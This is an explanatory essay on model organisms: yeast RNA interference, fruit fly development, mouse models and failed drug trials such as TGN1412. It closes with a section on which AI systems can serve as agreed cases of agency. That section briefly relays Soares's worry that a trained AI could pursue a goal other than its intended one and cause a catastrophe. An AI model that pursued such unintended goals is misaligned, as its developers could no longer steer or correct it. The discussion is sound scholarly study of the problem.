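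*Genome Diversity and Evolution in the Budding Yeasts (Saccharomycotina)* reports an argument that biologists would probably have discovered RNA interference earlier if baker's yeast had had it. This is plausible, though hard to test. Thousands of people were carefully studying one of the few eukaryotes that lack RNA interference, so they couldn't have found it there. That would have delayed the discovery without giving anyone a false theory.

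Baker's yeast and its closest relatives lack RNA interference, but several other yeasts in the same family have it, as does *Candida albicans*. Baker's yeast still has most of what RNA interference requires. According to *Diverse transposable element landscapes in pathogenic and nonpathogenic yeast models*, when researchers gave baker's yeast the Dicer and Argonaute genes of a related species, the cells began to silence one of their own retrotransposons.

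It is still unclear why baker's yeast lost RNA interference. One suggestion is that the loss let it keep "killer" viruses, which have double-stranded RNA and which RNA interference would destroy. Infected cells make a toxin that kills other yeast cells but not themselves. *The L-A dsRNA Virus and Its Satellites* disputes this explanation, partly because only a few percent of wild strains make the toxin and partly because the toxin works only in cool, acidic conditions. If the toxin were a great advantage, most strains should make it or at least resist it. Other fungi have also lost RNA interference. *The Evolutionary Significance of RNAi in the Fungal Kingdom* mentions *Ustilago maydis*, which lacks the main genes for it, although a close relative has them.

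In this case, biologists narrowed a general claim about baker's yeast. Yeast is an excellent model for how eukaryotic cells divide, but the absence of a mechanism in yeast is poor evidence that other eukaryotes lack it.

### Does choosing convenient species make this more likely?

Bolker and other critics have long worried that species chosen because they grow fast, stay small and breed easily are unusual in other ways. An animal that develops quickly may have evolved shortcuts, and a species may have a small genome because it has lost things that its relatives kept.

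The moth fly provides some evidence that the fruit fly, a standard model organism, is unusual. *Asymmetric chromatin accessibility underlies anterior-posterior axis specification in moth fly embryos* (Amiri, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a round of nuclear division in the early embryo takes about 10 minutes in the fruit fly and 30 in the moth fly. Ten minutes is too short for a fruit fly nucleus to copy a long gene, so the embryo can't make much use of long genes until the divisions slow down. At this stage, stretches of DNA in the moth fly both open up for use and close again, while those in the fruit fly only open. Amiri and colleagues suggest that the difference in speed may be the reason. If so, a biologist who took the fruit fly as typical would have mistaken a side effect of fast development for a general rule about embryos.

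But convenience doesn't explain all of these cases. Nearly all bacteria have continuous genes, including those that grow very slowly. Flies and mosquitoes in general seem to lack telomerase, whether or not they breed well in the lab. A simpler explanation that covers more of the cases is that every species is probably unusual in some respects, and a biologist who has looked closely at only one can't tell which. Biologists would still have this problem if they chose species at random, though choosing fast-breeding ones may make it worse.

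In *Experimental Systems* (2004), the historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger argues that biologists cannot know in advance how widespread a trait is and have to study more organisms to find out. He also thinks a model organism can make this harder. Once researchers have built their experiments around it, they may be slow to replace it with a better one, and it can become what the philosopher Gaston Bachelard called an "epistemological obstacle".

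The long RNA in animal nuclei may be an example. Biologists had puzzled over it for more than a decade, and they could have explained it by supposing that cells cut pieces out of the middle. They had learned from bacteria that messenger RNAs match their genes from end to end, which probably made this idea harder to think of. But that can't be the only reason for the delay, because they also couldn't isolate single animal genes until the 1970s.

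Checking whether the fruit fly is unusual is also difficult in practice, because it means studying another species without the fruit fly's strains, tools and databases. Amiri and colleagues had to assemble and annotate a moth fly genome before they could do their experiments. They wanted to test their main idea by blocking four genes at once, but moth fly embryos did not survive more than one injection.

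### How narrow is the sample?

There are around nine million species, and the NIH listed thirteen as model organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects biologists' complaints about this. Ralf Sommer objected that each established model organism is just one of many species in its group, and that together they don't cover the tree of life. Bolker and others objected that researchers who assume molecular processes are the same everywhere pay too little attention to variation. Bolker wanted biologists to study a wider range of species, while Sommer wanted them to study relatives of the species they already knew.

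Sommer's proposal seems particularly useful for finding cases like *bicoid*. Comparing a fruit fly with a mouse would show that mice don't have the gene, but not whether flies gained it or mice lost it. Researchers had to compare different flies and other insects to learn when *bicoid* arose and what does its job in species without it.

Critics often add that a handful of species have been crowding out the rest, but the evidence from publications is mixed. Michael Dietrich, Rachel Ankeny and Patrick Chen (2014) found that biologists had greatly increased their use of most of the NIH organisms since 1960. In the journal *Genetics*, the share of articles on other species fell sharply, to 25 percent in 2010. But those articles accounted for 75 percent of the biodiversity in the journal, and overall biodiversity there was about the same in 2010 as in 1960.

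Peirson and colleagues (2017) analysed 817,239 publications from a much wider range of journals. The diversity of organisms in them grew until the 1990s and then levelled off. Model organisms made up about 26 to 28 percent of the organisms used in the 1980s and 21 to 22 percent in the 2010s. Peirson and colleagues concluded that their data cast doubt on the common belief that a few model organisms increasingly dominate biomedical research.

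These results are compatible, since geneticists depend more on standard strains than most biologists do. They are good evidence against the claim that biologists in general have been abandoning other species. But they don't settle Bolker's complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that critics were mostly worried about particular fields, such as the evolution of development, where the trend may be different. And a count of species doesn't measure how carefully people generalise. A journal could publish articles on hundreds of species while its readers still based their idea of an embryo on the fruit fly.

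### The uses of an unusual organism

Biologists have sometimes chosen an organism because it is unusual. In 1929 the Danish physiologist August Krogh wrote that for many problems there is some animal on which they can be studied most conveniently. His example was a tortoise. Its windpipe divides high in the neck, so Christian Bohr, with whom Krogh worked, could study each lung separately without having to assume that other animals' windpipes divide there too.

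*Tetrahymena* was useful to Blackburn and Greider for a similar reason. A human cell has 92 chromosome ends, while a *Tetrahymena* cell has tens of thousands because it cuts much of its DNA into small pieces. This made it a very good place to look for telomerase, an enzyme that works on chromosome ends. *Tetrahymena* also has an unusual genetic code, in which two of the standard stop triplets code for an amino acid, but it was still a reliable guide to telomerase.

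The fruit fly has also remained useful for studying the head-to-tail axis. Biologists knew in detail which genes Bicoid acts on, so Amiri and colleagues could test whether the moth fly's *odd-paired* acts on the same ones. They found that it acts on only a small subset, mainly *homeobrain* and the *sloppy-paired* genes. Fruit fly researchers had paid little attention to these as targets of Bicoid. But beetles need *homeobrain* to form a head, and some beetle embryos grow a second tail end when researchers suppress it. Amiri and colleagues propose that these genes may have an older and more widespread role in forming the head end of insects than *bicoid* does. They still need to show that *odd-paired* acts on these genes directly and that their experiments didn't miss other important targets.

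## Why did results in mice so often fail in patients?

When biologists learned that most insects lack *bicoid*, they limited their claims about the gene to the flies that have it, and lost little by doing so. Medical researchers who try a drug on mice can't do the same, because they use the mouse as a surrogate for human patients, and a result that holds only for mice is of little use to them. The mouse also has to match patients in the side effects a drug causes.

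### How to give a mouse a human disease

Mice don't naturally get most of the diseases that doctors want to treat, so researchers have to produce something similar. One way is to injure or poison a healthy mouse. Researchers do this to imitate sepsis, for example, which is a dangerous whole-body reaction to infection. They either give the mouse endotoxin, a substance from the outer coat of certain bacteria, or puncture its gut so that bacteria leak out.

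Another way is to alter the mouse's genes. The disease amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) kills the nerve cells that control the muscles. In 1994 researchers gave mice many copies of the human gene *SOD1* with a mutation found in some families with ALS. The mice became paralysed and died within months. Researchers can also make "humanised mice" by putting human cells or tissues into mice bred to have a weak immune system.

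In 1984 the psychologist Paul Willner proposed three standards for judging animal models of depression, and researchers now apply them to other diseases. A model has face validity if its symptoms resemble those of patients, and construct validity if its illness has a similar cause. It has predictive validity if treatments affect it as they affect patients. The ALS mouse has good face validity because it loses the use of its legs as its nerve cells die. Its construct validity is good for patients with a *SOD1* mutation, but these patients make up only about 2 percent of people with ALS.

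An animal can give correct predictions without resembling a patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rabbits, which doctors once used to test for pregnancy. The rabbit reacted to a hormone in a pregnant woman's urine, though it was not a model of the woman herself. Psychiatric researchers also often use animals that don't closely resemble patients, because a mouse can't report symptoms such as hearing voices. They look for traits they can measure in both species, such as poor working memory, even when they don't know how the trait is connected to the cause of schizophrenia.

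Predictive validity matters most to patients, but researchers can check it directly only with treatments whose effects in people they already know. In the forced swim test, for instance, a mouse in a tank of water eventually stops swimming and floats. Early antidepressants made rodents swim for longer, so researchers used the test to look for new ones. A test chosen because it detects existing drugs may find more drugs of the same kind but miss ones that work differently.

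### The TGN1412 trial

The German company TeGenero made the antibody TGN1412 as a possible treatment for autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. It attached to CD28, a protein on the surface of T cells, which are white blood cells that direct immune responses. A T cell normally needs a strong signal from its receptor to become active, and CD28 adds a second signal. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, TGN1412 stimulated CD28 so strongly that the cell needed hardly any signal from the receptor.

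This sounds dangerous for people whose immune systems are already attacking them, but in rodents, similar antibodies mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. TeGenero then tested TGN1412 itself in monkeys. The review *TGN1412* explains that the company chose cynomolgus and rhesus monkeys because the outer part of their CD28, where the antibody attaches, has exactly the same sequence as in humans. The monkeys received repeated doses of up to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without serious harm.

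On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received a five-hundredth of that dose. All of them developed a cytokine storm, a massive release of the signalling proteins that cause inflammation. Within 16 hours, they were all in intensive care. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* reports that all six had multiple organ failure, while *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* reports that at least four did. All six men survived, some with permanent injuries.

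The usual explanation is that humans have CD28 on their effector memory T cells, which have responded to an infection before and react quickly to the next one. The same cells in those monkeys lack CD28, so the antibody could not activate in monkeys the type of cell that did the damage in people. *Living in LALA land* (2024) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because other cells must also bind the stem of the antibody before it can activate a T cell, and researchers seem to have underestimated that step.

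The results in mice were misleading for a different reason. Laboratory mice live in very clean cages, so they have had few infections and have few memory T cells. In 2019 Stephan Rosshart and colleagues implanted laboratory mouse embryos in wild mice, so the pups were born with wild mouse microbes. When they gave these mice an antibody of the same type, the regulatory T cells did not multiply, and the inflammatory response was more like the volunteers'. So at least part of the failure came from how researchers had kept the mice rather than from differences between mice and humans.

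Tests on human cells before the trial had given no warning either, because blood cells released no cytokines when researchers added dissolved TGN1412. Richard Stebbings and colleagues showed in 2007 that the cells did release them if the antibody was first fixed to a surface. The trial's design made things worse, because all six men received the drug at about the same time, before anyone could see how the first one reacted. An expert group set up by the British government later recommended starting with a single volunteer.

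### Two readings of the same data

A single disastrous trial can't show how often results in mice fail to hold in patients. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2013), Seok, Warren and colleagues tried to measure how closely mice resemble patients across thousands of genes. They studied severe inflammation, for which nearly 150 trials of drugs in critically ill patients had failed.

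When a gene's activity changes, so does the amount of RNA that cells copy from it. Seok and colleagues measured these changes in white blood cells from 167 patients with serious injuries, 244 with burns, and four volunteers given a low dose of endotoxin. They compared the changes with those in mice that had been injured, burned or given endotoxin, using 16 treated animals and 16 controls in each group. They selected the genes whose activity had changed substantially in people, 4,918 of which had a measured counterpart in mice.

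They then used R² to measure how well the size of the changes in one group matched the size in another. R² is 0 if there is no relation and 1 if the match is perfect. Between injured and burned patients, it was 0.91, and 97 percent of the genes changed in the same direction. Between patients and mice, R² was never above 0.09, and the three mouse models didn't match one another either. Between 47 and 63 percent of genes changed in the same direction in patients and mice, when chance alone would give 50 percent.

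Takao and Miyakawa (2014) reanalysed the same data and came to the opposite conclusion, as their title announces: *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They found correlations between 0.43 and 0.68, with 77 to 93 percent of genes changing in the same direction. (They used a rank correlation, which isn't on the same scale as R², but that accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.)

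The results depended on which genes each analysis included. Seok and colleagues included every gene whose expression had changed in people, regardless of how it responded in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa included only genes whose expression had changed in both species.

Suppose that 100 genes change in patients. In mice, 20 of them change in the same direction, 5 change in the opposite direction, and 75 hardly change. Measurements always fluctuate a little, so about half of those 75 will appear to change in the same direction as in patients. If all 100 genes are counted, about 57 agree, which is barely better than chance, but if the 75 are excluded first, 20 out of 25 agree, or 80 percent. These invented numbers fall within the ranges that the two groups reported.

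The 75 genes that did not change in mice are evidence that mice differ from people, so it is hard to justify leaving them out when judging how well mice mimic patients. Takao and Miyakawa defended their choice by pointing out that gene activity generally changes less in mice, so a cutoff suited to humans would miss real changes. That's a fair point about where to set the cutoff, but it doesn't justify saying that mice "greatly" mimic patients. Their result is still informative, because genes chosen for changing in both species need not change in the same direction. Mice and people do seem to share a response, but it is much smaller than the whole human one.

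Seok and colleagues anticipated the objection that starting from human genes had biased their comparison. They repeated the analysis starting from genes that had changed in mice, and the correlations among the mouse models rose to 0.22 at most. But their comparison had other weaknesses. The patients' burns covered about half of the body on average, and the mice's only a quarter, because mice with worse burns would not survive without intensive care. The patients had also received drugs, blood transfusions and surgery. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* (2023) questions comparing a varied group of people with a single inbred strain of mice, which are nearly identical genetically.

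Some of the differences are hard to attribute to the experiment. Gene activity returned to normal within four days in the mice but took one to six months or more in patients. Mice also tolerate endotoxin much better than people do. Relative to body weight, the dose that kills a mouse is hundreds of thousands of times larger than one reported to have sent a person into shock.

In *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016) avoided choosing a cutoff by using every gene they had data for and comparing whole pathways (groups of genes that work together). They measured how well the pathways that changed in one study predicted those that changed in another. The average score was 61 percent for pairs of human studies and 48 percent for pairs of one human and one mouse study. Results from mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus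 aureus*, and from mice with a punctured gut, matched most of the human studies about as well as the human studies matched each other. Results from mice given endotoxin through a tube into the stomach did not match the human studies at all.

This seems to be the most useful of the three analyses, because a researcher can act on it by choosing a better mouse model. It also supports Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda's view that one animal can carry several models, which have to be judged separately. Some commentators went much further than the data allowed. In response to Seok and colleagues, *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations* concluded that there was "no reason to believe" that mice would do better in any other field. But Seok and colleagues had said their results didn't apply to other uses of mice, as Harvard Medical School's *Of Men, Not Mice* reported at the time.

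### Drugs that didn't work in mice either

A drug that seemed to work in mice but failed in patients may never have worked in mice, so its failure is not necessarily evidence of a difference between species.

By 2008 at least 50 publications had described treatments that lengthened the lives of *SOD1* mice, but only one drug, riluzole, had been shown to help people with ALS. Sean Scott and colleagues at the ALS Therapy Development Institute used records of 5,429 of these mice to find out what else affected their lifespan. Females lived longer than males, and littermates tended to have similar lifespans. Some mice had lost copies of the added *SOD1* gene, which made their disease milder. A few such animals in the treated group could make a useless drug look effective, especially in a small study, and many published studies were small.

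Scott and colleagues then retested eight of the most prominent drugs in larger groups of mice, balancing sexes and litters between the treated and untreated animals. None of the drugs extended survival, and the researchers concluded that most of the published effects were probably noise. Doctors had already tested one of the eight, the antibiotic minocycline, in a trial with 412 patients, and those who took it got worse faster than those on placebo.

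Minocycline probably worked in neither mice nor humans, so it should not be counted as a treatment that worked only in mice. Riluzole is a better candidate for a real failure of the model. It has a modest benefit in patients, but Scott and colleagues found none in mice, so a laboratory relying on the better version of the test would have rejected the only drug that worked.

Stroke research has had a similar problem with study quality. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of 37 stroke treatments whose benefit shrank from animal studies to early trials, and again in large trials. Many of the animal researchers had not assigned animals to groups at random, or knew which ones had received the drug when they assessed them. Both mistakes tend to exaggerate the benefit.

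Other failures came from testing treatments under conditions unlike those of patients. Researchers often tried stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals typically received drugs about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, and people after about 19.4 minutes. A drug could fail in people because of this delay, even if people and animals would respond identically when treated at the same time.

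Ineichen and colleagues also mention a case where the difference between species is hard to dispute. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in both animals and patients, but in patients it also caused a rare and severe side effect. A virus that rodents don't carry was responsible, so researchers would not have seen the side effect even in a perfectly randomised study of thousands of mice.

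### How many treatments reach patients?

Ineichen and colleagues studied how often treatments tested in animals go on to help people. They traced what had happened to 367 treatments for 54 diseases, drawn from 122 systematic reviews. Of the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old, half had entered some kind of human study, 40 percent had entered a randomised trial, and 5 percent had regulatory approval. Treatments that reached a human study took a median of five years to do so, and those that were approved took a median of ten.

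Ineichen and colleagues found that 5 percent of treatments tested in animals went on to approval, counting treatments that failed in animals as well as those that succeeded. Some people misread this well-known figure. *The 5% Problem*, which argues for replacing animals, describes it as the approval rate for treatments that "succeed in animal studies". The other 95 percent did not all fail in people, since half of all the treatments were never tested in people. A treatment may be abandoned because it did badly in animals, which the tests are meant to detect, or because nobody would pay for a trial.

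The review also reported "86% concordance" between animal and human results. This figure is a ratio of success rates, averaged over 62 treatments, not the percentage of treatments that worked in animals and also worked in people. If eight out of ten animal studies of a treatment were positive, and seven out of ten clinical studies, the ratio would be about 0.88. The clinical studies included small ones without a control group. Overall, 79 percent of the animal studies and 62 percent of the clinical studies were positive, but only half of the randomised trials were.

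A high ratio can also arise because both kinds of study overestimate how well treatments work. The ratio for neurological diseases was 0.99, almost perfect agreement, in a field known for promising treatments that later disappoint. Ineichen and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They point out that melatonin and stem cells both did well against stroke in animals and in early trials, but that neither has become a standard treatment.

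Their sample may also overrepresent fields where something has succeeded, because they found treatments through reviews about the step from animals to humans, and people may be more likely to write such reviews in those fields. It also includes 49 treatments whose first published animal study appeared after the first human one, so the animals can't have been the reason for trying those treatments in people.

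Other counts give different results because they start from different samples. *Animal to human translation* lists several earlier ones. In one, about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials. Another compared six treatments in detail and found that the results in animals and humans agreed for three. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* looked at 1,257 studies of sudden injuries in rodents and found that 20 percent had led to trials for the same or a related condition. Among 83 drugs whose fate it could establish, only three were new drugs that regulators had approved for the condition tested, though another 29 had approval for something else.

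It is impossible to tell from these percentages how much of the failure is due to mice without knowing how often treatments fail when nobody has used animals to select them. Ineichen and colleagues suggest a comparison with medical devices, which are often developed without animals, and suspect that the success rate of devices could be just as modest.

### Steel's circle

To avoid another TGN1412, researchers need to know beforehand whether an animal is similar enough to a human in the respects that matter. The philosopher Daniel Steel called the difficulty of establishing this the "extrapolator's circle" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To know that mice respond to a drug as people do, a researcher seems to need to know how people respond, but if she already knows that, she doesn't need the mice. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks had used a similar argument in the 1990s to criticise animal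 research.

Steel argues that a researcher needs to know only some things about people to judge whether a result in animals applies to them. She first works out, step by step, how a cause produces its effect in the animal. Then she compares the animal with humans only at the steps where past experience suggests they are likely to differ. She can make fewer comparisons by concentrating on late steps, because an early difference that affects the outcome should also be visible later.

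His example is aflatoxin, a poison made by a mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, so one of the two must be a poor model for humans. In all three species, some liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a reactive substance that damages DNA, and others make that substance harmless. Mice produce at least as much of the reactive substance as rats do, so comparing only the first step would suggest that mice are in danger, but mice are much better at making it harmless. Researchers could measure this DNA damage in people who had eaten contaminated food, without waiting to see who got cancer, and they found that people were more like rats in this respect.

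This breaks the circle, because measuring DNA damage in people is much easier than finding out directly whether aflatoxin gives them cancer. Steel's critics mostly doubt that researchers often know enough to use his method. Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson argued in 2013 that biologists' knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, and that a mechanism found in the laboratory may behave differently outside it.

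TGN1412 supports the critics. TeGenero compared a step that might well have differed, the attachment of the antibody to CD28, and found a perfect match between monkeys and humans. Moving the CD28 gene between species, as Lee did with *cdc2*, would not have helped either, because the proteins were alike and the species differed in which cells made them. Steel could reply that the company should have compared a later step, such as the release of cytokines by human cells, but researchers had tested that step too and got the wrong result.

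Steel's method therefore probably works best when biologists already understand a mechanism well and want to know which animal's results to trust. It helps much less with a new type of drug, when nobody knows yet which steps to suspect. Side effects are especially difficult, since they often come through a different mechanism from the one researchers were studying.

### Replacing animal tests

The main ethical framework for animal research is older than most of this evidence. In 1959 William Russell and Rex Burch proposed that scientists refine their experiments to reduce suffering, use fewer animals, and replace them where possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these "3Rs" became widely accepted in the 1980s and are now part of many official policies, including the European Commission's.

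In December 2022, the US Congress removed the requirement that developers test a new drug on animals before trying it on people, and allowed them to use other methods, such as human cells or computer models. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, published a plan to make animal studies of drug safety the exception within three to five years. It started with antibodies like TGN1412, a sensible choice because many of them attach only to human proteins or to those of a few monkey species. In December 2025 it proposed letting developers of some antibodies shorten or skip long studies in monkeys. But developers still have to convince the FDA that a drug is safe enough to try on people, and animal data remain a common way to do so.

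A 2010 directive made fully replacing animals in research the European Union's stated goal, and requires scientists to use a method without animals if EU law recognises one. Since 2013 the EU has banned the sale of cosmetics newly tested on animals. Regulators still generally expect animal data before a medicine's first human trial, though they can accept alternatives. In 2023 the European Commission promised a roadmap for ending animal tests of chemical safety, and planned to finish the roadmap by early 2026. Britain published its own strategy in November 2025.

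Hunter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, saw a paradox in plans to replace model organisms with computer models and human tissue. Biologists could do this if they understood the basic mechanisms well enough, but gaining that understanding would take a great deal more work on model organisms.

The replacements also have to pass the same tests as the mouse. A few human liver cells on a plastic chip come from the right species but still differ from a patient. In 2022 Lorna Ewart and colleagues tested such a chip with 27 drugs whose effects on the liver were already known from patients who had taken them. The chip detected 87 percent of the harmful drugs, including some that had passed animal tests.

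## Which AI systems could serve as agreed cases of agency?

Many researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, want to study agents, but they don't agree on which systems are agents or on how to find out. Their problem is more basic than the one in testing drugs on mice, where researchers disagree about how well a mouse stands in for a patient but know what a patient is.

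### Clarity first or cases first?

The best-known argument for clarifying the concepts first comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) calls this work "deconfusion", by which he means making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, he was no longer confused, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

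Soares's main argument starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without any model of the process. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but the resulting brains pursue things that only tended to accompany having descendants. That is why people eat ice cream and use birth control. Engineers might similarly train a very capable AI towards one target and find that it pursues another. To prevent this, they would need to know what it means to aim a system at a target, and Soares admits that he can't explain "optimization" or "aiming" without some risk of talking nonsense. He thinks the more powerful the system, the more precise these concepts have to be.

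Soares also gives a reason to distrust easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, reason only about a board. That is one reason nobody needs to worry about them taking over the world, even on a vastly bigger computer. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. Soares can't say exactly what that involves, though he thinks a hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits somehow does it and a chess program doesn't. If he is right, researchers could study board-game programs for years without encountering the problem they most need to solve. Similarly, baker's yeast had lost RNA interference, so studying it couldn't have led anyone to discover that process.

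One case for starting with examples draws on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2016 argument that people might build advanced AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, advanced AI may work much like existing systems, and researchers can begin by making those safe.

Soares's own example from the history of science also partly supports this side. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic effects, guided by intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few equations. Soares argues that physicists could build on Faraday's intuitions quickly only after Maxwell formalised them. That's fair, but Maxwell needed Faraday's results to have something to formalise.

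Kuhn's point about Ohm's law applies here. If a researcher decides now that an agent must contain an explicit procedure for searching through possible plans, she rules out, without evidence, that a system could be an agent in some other way.

In 2018 MIRI's researchers were also writing software to test their intuitions. In December 2020 MIRI announced that this line of research had largely failed. The failure is some evidence that confused concepts are hard to clarify directly, but it doesn't show that it is safe to build powerful AI without clarifying them.

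Much of the disagreement seems to depend on how many mistakes researchers can safely make. Geneticists had wrong ideas about the gene for decades and could correct them by experimenting on more flies. Soares thinks advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and people may not get to correct a mistake that leads to one.

### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

AI researchers have previously proposed chess as their field's equivalent of the fruit fly, *Drosophila*. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces the comparison to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. When Kronrod had to justify using an expensive computer at a Moscow physics institute to play correspondence chess in 1965, he replied that chess was the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, was the first to publish the comparison,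 in 1973, and it was common by the end of the decade.

Chess shared many of the fly's practical advantages. Its rules are exact, and it is clear who has won. Players already had a notation for recording games, so programmers could draw on a huge stock of old ones. Players also had a rating system, which could be used to measure progress. Many people considered chess the height of human intelligence, and Simon expected a successful chess machine to reveal something about how people think.

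In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess. A computer can't examine every possible game, because a player has about 38 legal moves to choose from and a typical game between masters lasts 84 turns. Shannon suggested two ways to reduce the search. A "Type A" program considers nearly every move but looks only a few turns ahead, while a "Type B" program follows a few promising lines further, as strong players seemed to do. Shannon preferred Type B but worked out only Type A in detail.

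His Type A program used a method called minimax. Suppose that White has two possible moves and Black has two replies to each. The program scores each resulting position, giving higher scores to positions that are better for White. Black's replies to the first move lead to scores of +5 and −3, and the replies to the second lead to +1 and 0. Black will pick whichever reply is worse for White, so the first move is worth −3 and the second is worth 0, and White should make the second. A program that looks further ahead repeats this calculation, working backwards from the last positions it has scored.

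Minimax programs were robust and easy to write, they won tournaments, and they improved whenever someone built a faster computer. By the early 1970s programmers had almost abandoned Type B. Ensmenger argues that this shift steered AI research towards fast searching and away from ideas that might have been useful elsewhere, much as work on the fruit fly had drawn biologists towards heredity and away from embryos. Meanwhile, psychologists found that human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely mostly on recognising patterns, so the programs' progress at chess did not explain how people play it.

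In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions per second. IBM took the machine apart soon afterwards and never explained its workings well enough to satisfy other researchers. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had started breeding *Drosophila* for racing in 1910. He wrote that this would have produced some science, but mainly very fast fruit flies.

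McCarthy's complaint seems right about the programmers' goals. Morgan kept his white-eyed flies, which survived less well than normal ones, because he could learn from crossing them. But a programmer who wants to win a chess tournament has no reason to keep a weaker program just because it plays in an interesting way.

Ensmenger blamed minimax more than chess itself, and later work seems to support him. When he wrote in 2011, the best Go programs played only like advanced amateurs, and some researchers hoped that Go would make a better fruit fly because minimax is of little use for it. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It examines far fewer positions than Deep Blue did and chooses them much more selectively, so it is closer to the Type B program that Shannon wanted. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues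 published the kind of result McCarthy had hoped chess would produce. They reported that AlphaZero had come to represent many of the concepts that human chess players use, although nobody had taught it any.

### From thermostats to tool-using agents

A set of examples should include some things that clearly aren't agents, just as the boy at the zoo needed to see geese to learn what a swan was. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water very well, but it isn't trying to. The paper takes humans as the most typical agents. The machines people argue about are somewhere between the rock and humans.

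The thermostat is the traditional minimal case. It turns the heating on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used it to ask how little a system needs before people can usefully explain its behaviour by a goal. People agree on how a thermostat works but still disagree about whether it is an agent, so more experiments on thermostats wouldn't help. This makes it a poor exemplar, though asking whether it is an agent is a quick way to learn what someone means by "agent".

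AlphaZero is a clearer case. Before each move, it looks ahead through possible continuations and picks a move that seems likely to win, so most researchers would probably accept that it plans and that its goal is to win the game. They can be confident of this because its designers wrote the search procedure and defined what counts as winning. But that limits what they can learn from it about today's language models, which have no hand-written search procedure and, if they plan, learned to do so in training. AlphaZero also has the limitation that Soares described, since it acts only on a game board.

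Some small networks have learned to plan without a built-in search. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied one that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The researchers could predict from the network's internal activity which way it would later push the boxes, and when they altered that activity, the network carried out a different plan. This is fairly strong evidence of planning, and other laboratories can check it because the network is small enough to copy and examine in detail.

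Even a small network can have an unclear goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained one to find cheese in mazes, but always put the cheese in the top right corner. Its behaviour in training couldn't show whether it was pursuing the cheese or the corner, just as pointing at a tiger doesn't show whether you mean tigers or mammals. Langosco's group resolved this by varying one feature at a time. When they moved the cheese, the network still found its way through the mazes well, but it usually went to the corner.

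The systems that most worry alignment researchers are the tool-using agents that AI companies now sell. Someone gives a language model an objective, and the model issues a command to a software tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. Researchers largely agree that these systems pursue objectives over many steps. They disagree about whether the model has goals of its own, and whether its behavior in one setting reliably predicts its behavior in another. Companies also replace their models every few months and often keep them private, so two laboratories can't always study the same one. Models that anyone can download are closer to a standard strain of mouse, because different laboratories can get the same one and keep using it.

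### Testing definitions on a mouse

Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier accounts of what an agent is. Richard Ngo's account requires self-awareness, planning and several other features. Alex Flint's describes a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of outcomes, but doesn't distinguish the agent from its surroundings within that part. Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

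Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the ground. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

- if it goes right, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
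- if it goes left, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If the cheese is usually on the right, a mouse that wants it should go right. But a clockwork mouse that always rolls right would do just as well, so watching the two wouldn't reveal which was the agent. An experimenter can find out by swapping the probabilities, so that going right succeeds only 30 percent of the time. The real mouse learns to go left, while the clockwork one keeps rolling right.

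The experimenter can also change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 percent of the time. The cheese is back on the right, but the mouse now has the best chance of reaching it by setting off to the left. An animal that simply runs towards the smell of cheese would fail this test, even if it had passed the first. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough experiments of this kind can show which parts of a system are making decisions and what those decisions are for.

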